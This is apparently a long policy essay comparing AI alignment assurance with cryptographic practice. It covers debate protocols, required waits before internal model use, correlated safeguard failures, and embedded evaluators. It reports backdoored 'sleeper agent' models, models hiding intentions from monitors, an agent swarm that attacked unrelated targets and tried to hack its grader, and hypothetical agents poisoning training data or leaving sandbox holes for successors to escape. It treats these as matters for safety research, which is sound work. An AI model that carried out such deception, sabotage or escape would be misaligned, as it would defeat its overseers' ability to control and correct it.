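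The three also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing them.

In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up when people tried out debates on physics questions. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but has to show the judge the mistake, and a randomly chosen step has a 1% chance of containing it. Telling the judge that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

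The theorem was still correct, but it assumed perfect debaters who would always find the bad step. Real debaters might need an infeasible amount of computation to find it. Proofs in cryptography have failed to protect users in the same way, when an attacker did something the proof's assumptions left out.

In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can check.

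The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. In the example, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

That is low enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. A prover that can't locate the mistake can't identify which of the 100 estimates to challenge, so it has no reliable way to win.

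In the same example, raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% sharply increases the probability of the conclusion, to about 90%. An honest prover with such an argument could fail to establish a true claim because of a tiny error in the estimates. The repaired method's guarantee therefore covers only questions with a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates change a little, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

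Within about seven years, researchers published a design for debate, a precise claim about it, a weakness in it and a repair that states its assumptions. This is close to how cryptographers treat a new scheme, but the attackers were not very independent. Christiano helped propose debate and find the weakness, and Irving helped propose debate and repair it.

The theorems also assume ideal players, but a company would have to use trained models as debaters. These might miss good arguments or win by exploiting the judge's blind spots. So people could come to trust the protocol after a long record, but they would still need to test each new pair of debaters.

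### Small demonstrations of failure

Researchers build small examples of dangerous models so they can study how one might fail before one appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models.

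Such experiments somewhat resemble attacks on a cipher with fewer rounds, since in both cases researchers study a version of the problem they can handle. The experiments can also measure how good the testers are, because somebody knows the right answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

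A planted flaw shows that a method can fail, but not that ordinary training would produce such a flaw. The 1993 attack on MD5 had the same limitation, since it relied on starting values that the real hash function doesn't allow, but it was still a good reason to doubt the design.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic researchers later showed that a very simple detector based on the sleeper agents' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the agents were about to write bad code. The researchers cautioned that the detector's success might be a side effect of how the flaw was planted.

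A deeper problem with comparing small AI models to reduced-round ciphers is that a small model is a less capable opponent for the people trying to control it. Removing rounds weakens the cipher but not its attackers, so if the best cryptanalysts can't break seven rounds, they almost certainly can't break ten. Testing an alignment method on a small model is more like giving the full cipher to a beginner. Success is little evidence that the method would work on a stronger model, which might notice tests more often or find loopholes that the small one missed.

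Researchers can get closer to a reduced-round attack by weakening the defence and keeping the opponent strong. In the 2018 debate experiment, the judge saw six pixels while the debaters saw the whole image. A developer could likewise have its most capable model try to slip bad code past a much weaker monitor. If the weak monitor catches the code, a better one probably would too. The test works only if the model really tries, which Claude Mythos Preview at first did not do with AES. The test also covers only the strongest opponent available today.

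Researchers can also repeat an experiment on models of increasing size and look for a trend, as cryptanalysts do with increasing numbers of rounds. The results so far are mixed. The sleeper agents' flaw was harder to remove from larger models, while the methods that Chen and colleagues tested kept working as the models grew. Extrapolation is riskier in alignment because larger models are harder to align, whereas extra rounds make a cipher harder to attack. A method that works up to a certain model size may stop working beyond it. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and have seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence of how well the methods will work as models become more capable.

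## How long are AI models tested before use, and what would a required wait buy?

Developers usually try a new alignment method on a new model, so the method's first serious trial lasts about as long as that model's testing. Companies decide for themselves how long to test. In late 2026 several people proposed a required wait, mostly because companies now use new models to help build the next ones.

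### Testing before release

In 2023 OpenAI gave its safety testers six months with GPT-4. By April 2025 it was giving them days with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this reckless, and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covers the same story, but both articles rest on one Financial Times report, so they are not separate evidence. They also describe only one company at one time.

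Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Benchmark scores can mislead, since Anthropic found that models with nearly equal scores on its blackmail tests behaved differently elsewhere.

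Testing does sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its schedule slipped by only weeks.

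But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from the evaluation group METR to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public. Most employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos from late February 2026. Anthropic first released a model of that class for general use on June 9, more than three months later. If the early version had been quietly spoiling Anthropic's research, a careful test in May would have come too late to prevent it.

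### Five proposed waits

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that it was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow down enough for them to align and safeguard their models and for outsiders to confirm that they have.

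He became more specific on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements, including a waiting period. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

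Others had already proposed something similar. In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. Two days after Amodei's second essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed amending its plan to let the public use the model during the wait (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*).

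| Proposal | Length | What the company may not do | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Use the model in research to make future models more capable | When training ends |
| Amodei's law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same | When training ends |
| Anna Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing | When an auditor receives the model's hash |
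| Patel | At least 90 days | Use the model to build its successor | When the public can use the model |
| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps 9 months | Use the model for AI research | When training ends |

Under Amodei's rule, a company could use its new model for safety research, or for accounting, from the first day. Someone would have to decide which research counts as safety research, which is difficult because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. For example, a better way to find a model's mistakes also helps people build a more capable model. Anna Wang's rule avoids most of this difficulty because it bars nearly all internal use.

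It is also hard to say when training ends, since developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run. In Anna Wang's scheme, the wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's exact weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The developer does this for each version, or checkpoint, it wants to test, and the auditor can later check that the company is using the tested version. Training can continue, but the result is a new version with a new hash and its own wait. The company's staff therefore always work with a version that is at least 10 days old and stayed fixed while people tested it. Cryptographers take it for granted that what they test stays fixed, but few alignment tests can offer this.

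A company might also try to avoid the rule by improving its model in steps too small to trigger the wait. Five steps of 5% each make a model about 28% better. Anna Wang proposes comparing every version with the last model that completed its wait, so the small steps add up. She also allows an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can release that version early for that job only.

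None of these rules would be easy to enforce, because a company could obey them on the computers its auditors watch and break them on the others. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that auditors can't verify any delay to internal use without checked records of what the company's computers are doing.

### How much a wait slows research

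Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Two groups' estimates of the resulting slowdown are smaller than one might expect.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks at the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two earlier milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

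| Wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are so short mainly because the company continues its research during the wait. It works with the best model it is still allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

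Suppose each new model requires as much research as unaided people could do in 12 months. The previous model didn't speed up research, the newest one doubles its speed, and each later model doubles it again. The company must wait two months before using each new model for research.

| Next model | Research speed with the newest model | Months needed, no wait | Months needed, two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
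| First | 2 times | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 4 times | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 8 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 16 times | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 11.25 | 15 |

Take the second row. During the two-month wait the company works at double speed with its older model, and gets through four months' worth of research. The other eight months' worth takes two months at the new speed, so the whole job takes four months instead of three. In general, if the older model gives a fraction r of the new model's research speed, a wait of length L delays the next model by

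L × (1 − r),

as long as the next model takes longer than the wait. Here r is 1/2, so two months of waiting costs one month. If the older model were 90% as useful, a 60-day wait would cost only six days. The cost comes round again with each new model, which is how a 14-day wait can end up delaying superintelligence by 37 days.

In the last row, the company finishes the fourth model after a month and a half, before the rule allows it to use the third one for research. From then on, finished models accumulate during the wait. If research speeds up that much, a fixed wait covers more and more progress, which is one argument for letting an agency lengthen it.

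The real estimates come from a much more detailed simulation, but they depend on many assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. He assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has only promised an experiment. His figures are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's estimates agree fairly well with Lifland's, but they use the AI Futures Project's own model of how progress speeds up, so they don't independently confirm his.

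In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal in its current form would not do that. In their results, a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the 14-day wait added 2.6 days for each day, so the return seems to fall as waits get longer. By the same rough arithmetic, the nine-month rule might add about a year and a half, but that extrapolates far beyond the waits they modelled.

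Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model, Axios reported (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland says the delay is six weeks and estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

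Limiting the amount of research seems to work better than limiting which model does it. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, the company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) by a year (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). They think even that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

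Lifland and Dean judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as required waits, or slightly better (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo, 2026). They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits. They also describe a freeze, which would permanently bar companies from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research.

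### Time to look for flaws

A required wait can be worth having even if it hardly delays superintelligence, because testers may find a problem with a model before it starts work on its successor. Lifland and colleagues wanted their nine-month rule partly to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align the next model to itself. Patel suggests, for example, that a group of AI agents inside a company could poison the training data for future models, or leave holes in the closed-off systems where the company tests them so that the next generation could escape easily.

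So the 14-day trial looks much better as a time to inspect models than as a way to slow AI down. Whether 14 days is enough depends on what the testers do and what kind of flaw they are looking for.

Rare flaws are easier to find, because testers can run many copies of a model at once. If they ran 10,000 trials a day for 14 days and saw no failures, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 in 47,000, at least in situations like the tests. But a flaw that appears only after an agent has been working for three weeks won't show up in a 14-day test, however many copies they run. Anna Wang would let the wait grow because she expects more capable models to have more problems that are hard to trigger quickly, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

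In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in what people call the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei says that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Testing one agent at a time might never have revealed any of this. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers, so for him the roughly four months that a 60-day wait might gain would matter.

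A required wait doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to test the model. The AI work that uncovered HAWK's flaw took only about 60 hours, so a company could do a lot of testing in two weeks if it paid for it. Amodei thinks earlier proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the alignment of those models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers would learn a great deal from studying them for an extra year.

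To get models more scrutiny, Patel proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He argues that every problem a company must solve before releasing a model is one it must also solve before trusting the model to build its successor. For example, if its monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next training run. He compares a company that keeps a model internal because it is too dangerous to release, with someone who leaves a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. Brinton had made much the same proposal in November, but without a fixed wait.

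The argument is strong when the danger is the model itself, but weaker when the danger is the people using it. A company knows its own employees, who are unlikely to want a biological weapon, and can watch them closely. It can't do that with hundreds of millions of strangers, and one determined person among them might get past the safeguards. A model could therefore be too risky to release but acceptable for some uses inside the company. Patel does allow companies time to build safeguards before release, and says a public model might refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals can't use it for theirs.

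He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody acts. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes people away from building the next model. New releases may also provoke the public or the government as AI takes over more jobs. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first has little reason to release its best models, and if it doesn't, outsiders will lose their chance to examine them.

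### The method behind the model

Each of these clocks starts with a model, not when a company invents or publishes a new alignment method. A company could therefore devise a method in January, use it to train a model in February and finish a 14-day wait in March. People would then have spent two weeks testing one model trained with the method, and they might never learn what the method was.

That is a short time to find a weakness in an idea. Debate had been public for more than two years before anyone described the obfuscated arguments problem, so a wait of 90 days or even nine months would have been too short.

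A flaw in a training method can also spread during the wait. Anna Wang considered blocking training of the next version as well as use of the current one, but decided against it. She thought developers would submit fewer versions for testing if each one delayed their training, and that improvements would build up during the delay and then arrive all at once. Those are good reasons, but without such a block, the company can train a second model with the same new method while people are still testing the first. If someone finds a flaw in the method on the last day, both models may already have it.

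The nine-month rule does better here, though mostly by accident. A model that finished training nine months ago can only contain alignment methods at least that old, so people will have had nine months or more to see how those methods turned out before the model helps to build anything. But the company could still use its newest model, with its newest method, for every other purpose straight away, and a method gains little from getting older if nobody outside the company knows about it.

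A method could also build up a record over several models, as some of Anthropic's are doing, because the company learns more about the method from each model's test. For outsiders to benefit, companies would have to say which methods they used on each model and publish the results, including the bad ones.

Copying the cryptographers and barring new alignment methods until they have been public for a year or two could easily backfire. Most people can keep using AES while a new cipher is on trial, because AES works, but an alignment team that has to wait may be stuck with an older method it knows is poor. Anthropic, for example, found training that nearly eliminated misbehaviour in its blackmail tests. Holding that training back for two years would have meant two years of either worse models or no new ones. Alignment teams are in a position more like that of websites that still depend on RSA,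 for which the newer scheme is the safer choice despite its shorter record.

### Is the wait too short?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the race to build superintelligence to stop, had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's September essay seemed to him like an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he changed this to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

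Häggström supposes that there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. He also assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that all progress stops during each 14-day trial. The trials would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is more than twice what Gould and Bostock found, because of the assumption that progress stops. Häggström still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

Häggström's moral objection doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days but has not adopted one at Anthropic without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

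Lifland is friendlier: he calls the proposal promising, recommends a longer wait, and sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice. But he rejects the idea, which he takes Amodei to be suggesting, that a slowdown in one country could make the risk very small. He doesn't believe that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, and he thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if China is determined to race regardless.

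Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise of Amodei's plan, which he sums up as the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. He agrees that carelessness would make things worse and that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the same is true of future systems.

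Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing altogether. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align much more capable models. If an extra year or two is enough, a wait of six months or more might provide it, perhaps together with a cap on computing power. If it takes ten years, every wait proposed so far is far too short and would mainly give people time to negotiate something stronger.

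### Rivals

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

By Lifland's estimates, a company that alone adopted the 14-day wait throughout would reach fully automated AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and one that adopted the 60-to-90-day wait would reach it about two months later. A leading company may be able to stay ahead after a two-week delay, but a two-month delay could put it behind a close rival, and then the most capable models would come from a company that doesn't wait. A law that applied to every American company would remove this problem. Amodei notes that some kinds of agreement between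 competitors are legally difficult and would need the government's help.

A law would not bind Chinese companies. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants to keep the controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, agrees with him on this.

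How long a delay the United States can accept depends on how one measures its lead over China. If the lead is a few months of research, a delay of two to five months could use up most of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead that matters is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI systems a country can put to work on research and how many experiments they can run. A country with nine times the computing power could slow down for a while and still catch up quickly.

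Parrack discusses several ways this could go wrong. China might pool its computers while American companies keep theirs apart. If four American companies split their country's total equally, each would have a little over twice as much as China, although together they would have nine times as much. Export controls might also fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

A slowdown in the United States would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies train their own models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and might steal American methods or the models themselves. Lifland and colleagues point out that less capable American models would give them less to copy. This counts against Patel's amendment, because companies could distil a model during the 90 days it is open to the public. Even if the model refused to do AI research, they could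 still train on its other answers.

Lifland thinks the main problem remains that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years alignment will need, so any wait that only American companies observe will have to end too early.

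## What could stand in for years of scrutiny when deployment will not wait?

Cryptographers can't always wait either, as the threat from quantum computers shows. They have ways to use a young scheme while limiting the harm if it fails, and AI developers could adapt most of them in some form. The AI versions work least well against failures that nobody can undo.

### Hybrids and agile systems

OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote servers, has used a hybrid by default since April 2022, three months before NIST chose its first post-quantum schemes. When two computers connect, they agree on one secret number using an elliptic curve and another using a lattice scheme called Streamlined NTRU Prime. They join the two numbers end to end, hash the result and derive the encryption keys from the hash. An attacker who recovers only one of the numbers can't compute the hash.

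OpenSSH also has agility. At the start of each connection, the two computers exchange lists of the methods they support and use the first on the client's list that the server also supports. After NIST published ML-KEM, the developers added a hybrid based on it, and in April 2025 they made the hybrid the default. Updated computers began using it with each other and kept using older methods with the rest, so nobody had to update every server on the same day.

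Old entries on such a list can be dangerous. In 2015, researchers showed with the Logjam attack that someone interfering with a web connection could trick both sides into using a deliberately weak method left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Agility also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, but a hybrid does.

An AI company can switch more easily than the administrators of a million servers, because its models usually run on computers it controls. It can replace a bad model for all its customers at once, unless it has let people download the weights. But it needs a replacement ready, and last year's model may have had the same alignment training as the bad one. Switching also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If the model spent three months writing the company's code and preparing data for its successor, somebody has to check all that work.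 Any copy that has escaped to other computers will also keep running.

### Two protections that fail together

CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes "based on different mathematical foundations", so that one discovery is unlikely to break both.

Suppose each of two protections has a 0.25 chance of failing. That is roughly how NIST's post-quantum candidates did, since a quarter of those that survived the first round broke within five years. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or one in 16. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the chance is

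p² + ρ·p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that each one fails. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.1875, or about 0.16. Once the first protection has failed, the second now has a 62.5% chance of failing too.

| Chance that each fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Correlation multiplies the chance of a joint failure most when the protections are good. In the last row, it makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely. By the formula, the chance of a joint failure is at least ρ times p, so with a correlation of 0.5, a second protection can at best halve the risk.

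A hybrid of any two of the four NIST candidates that fell to a single paper in 2020 would have been nearly useless.

### Do alignment methods fail independently?

OpenAI combines alignment training, sandboxes (closed-off environments in which a model runs), safeguards that block certain outputs, and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026. These protections work in different ways, which is encouraging. For example, a sandbox doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do, so a flaw in the alignment training wouldn't by itself weaken the sandbox.

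But a model that knows when people are watching could defeat several of them by behaving well in training and testing and hiding its intentions from a monitor. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is looking into this at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the reasoning is undetectable, reassuring answers to the other three questions will be worth much less.

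The best direct evidence on independence comes from other kinds of system. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported something similar in 2025 for more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

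Neither study measured alignment methods, but a developer could do so by collecting 400 known bad actions and running each protection on them separately. Suppose a filter misses 100 and a monitor also misses 100. Both will miss about 25 of the same actions if their misses are unrelated, and about 62 if the correlation is 0.5. This test would cover only the kinds of failure people already know about. Until developers publish counts of shared misses, it is safer to assume a substantial correlation and to pair alignment training with limits on what the model can do.

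### Starting where failures are cheap

In July 2016 Google began testing New Hope, a lattice scheme less than a year old, on a small share of connections between Chrome and Google's servers. It combined New Hope with an elliptic-curve key exchange and ended the trial that November. New Hope slowed a typical connection by about a millisecond. The trial couldn't establish whether the scheme was secure, because anyone who had broken it could have kept quiet.

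AI developers can learn more from a trial like this, because many alignment failures show up in the model's work. A company could at first limit a model trained with a new method to tasks whose results people can check and throw away, then expand its role as its record grows.

Suppose the model completes 30,000 such tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of thumb from earlier, its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the company then gives it 1,000 tasks where any failure would be irreversible, the chance of at least one failure could still be nearly 10%. To get that chance below 1%, the model would first need to complete about 300,000 tasks without a serious failure.

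Even that assumes the model behaves the same way when more is at stake. Results from Anthropic's blackmail tests give reason for doubt, since training that worked in one kind of situation did little in others. A model might also recognise that designing its successor matters far more than sorting invoices, and behave differently. So a good record is most useful when each new job closely resembles the last. It helps least with the first job where a failure would be permanent, because the model has no record of such jobs.

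The usual order of release doesn't solve this. OpenAI describes three stages, from sandboxed research to internal use to public release. The number of users grows at each stage, but the potential harm may not, because internal use can include research on the next model. Starting with low stakes would mean keeping the model away from that research until it has a track record in safer work.

### Deciding in advance what would count

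HAWK's designers had stated its security level in advance, so there was little to argue about when an attack beat that level. AI developers could likewise decide in advance which findings would make them withdraw a model or stop using an alignment method.

AI developers have tried something like this with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the version Anthropic showed to METR was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

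In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that depends on whether an uncertain number is above or below two is easy to dispute, particularly when the company that would have to act also does the measuring.

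In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case "should not count", because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions. He would let a company relax a rule if it had good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he wants the bar to be much higher than it is now, especially when the change would help with a pending decision.

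A company could write a better rule by setting the burden of proof in advance, treating a threshold as crossed unless outside evaluators were 90% sure that it hadn't been. An estimate just under two, with a value above two still plausible, might well have triggered that rule.

For an alignment method, the findings that trigger the rule might include a high rate of misbehaviour on an audit the training team had never seen, or signs that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. The rule should also cover other models trained with the same method, and the work they have done. It saves time that people would otherwise spend arguing after a discovery, as they did for years over SHA-1. But it takes effect only after somebody discovers a problem, which is too late if the first sign of trouble is a disaster.

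### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that information and report their conclusions.

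| Evaluators | What they assess | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic: six people | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions, but cannot veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI: six people for four months | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
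| Transluce, at OpenAI: six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, describes the first arrangement, which began in October. The other two belong to a pilot that OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise.

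Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

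The ban on publishing results about internal models is serious because those models are the most likely to help build the next generation. The public could learn a good deal about an older model but nothing about the one being used for that research. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument, as METR did at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but judged that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

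Readers can't always check the evaluators in turn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about the rest. The right to describe the gaps is still valuable. Transluce can also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, which will give readers some idea of how thoroughly Transluce could investigate. This is close to the information CIRG wants AI companies to give cryptographers about failed attacks.

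Embedded evaluators can see things that years of outside testing might never reveal, such as how a model behaved during training. But they can't replace a large and varied crowd of attackers, which may include people no company would have known to invite, like those who broke SIKE. Outsiders also can't repeat a test on a model they can't use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

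Money could help build expertise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work. It also notes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The source of funding matters because an evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it.

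### AI systems that search for flaws

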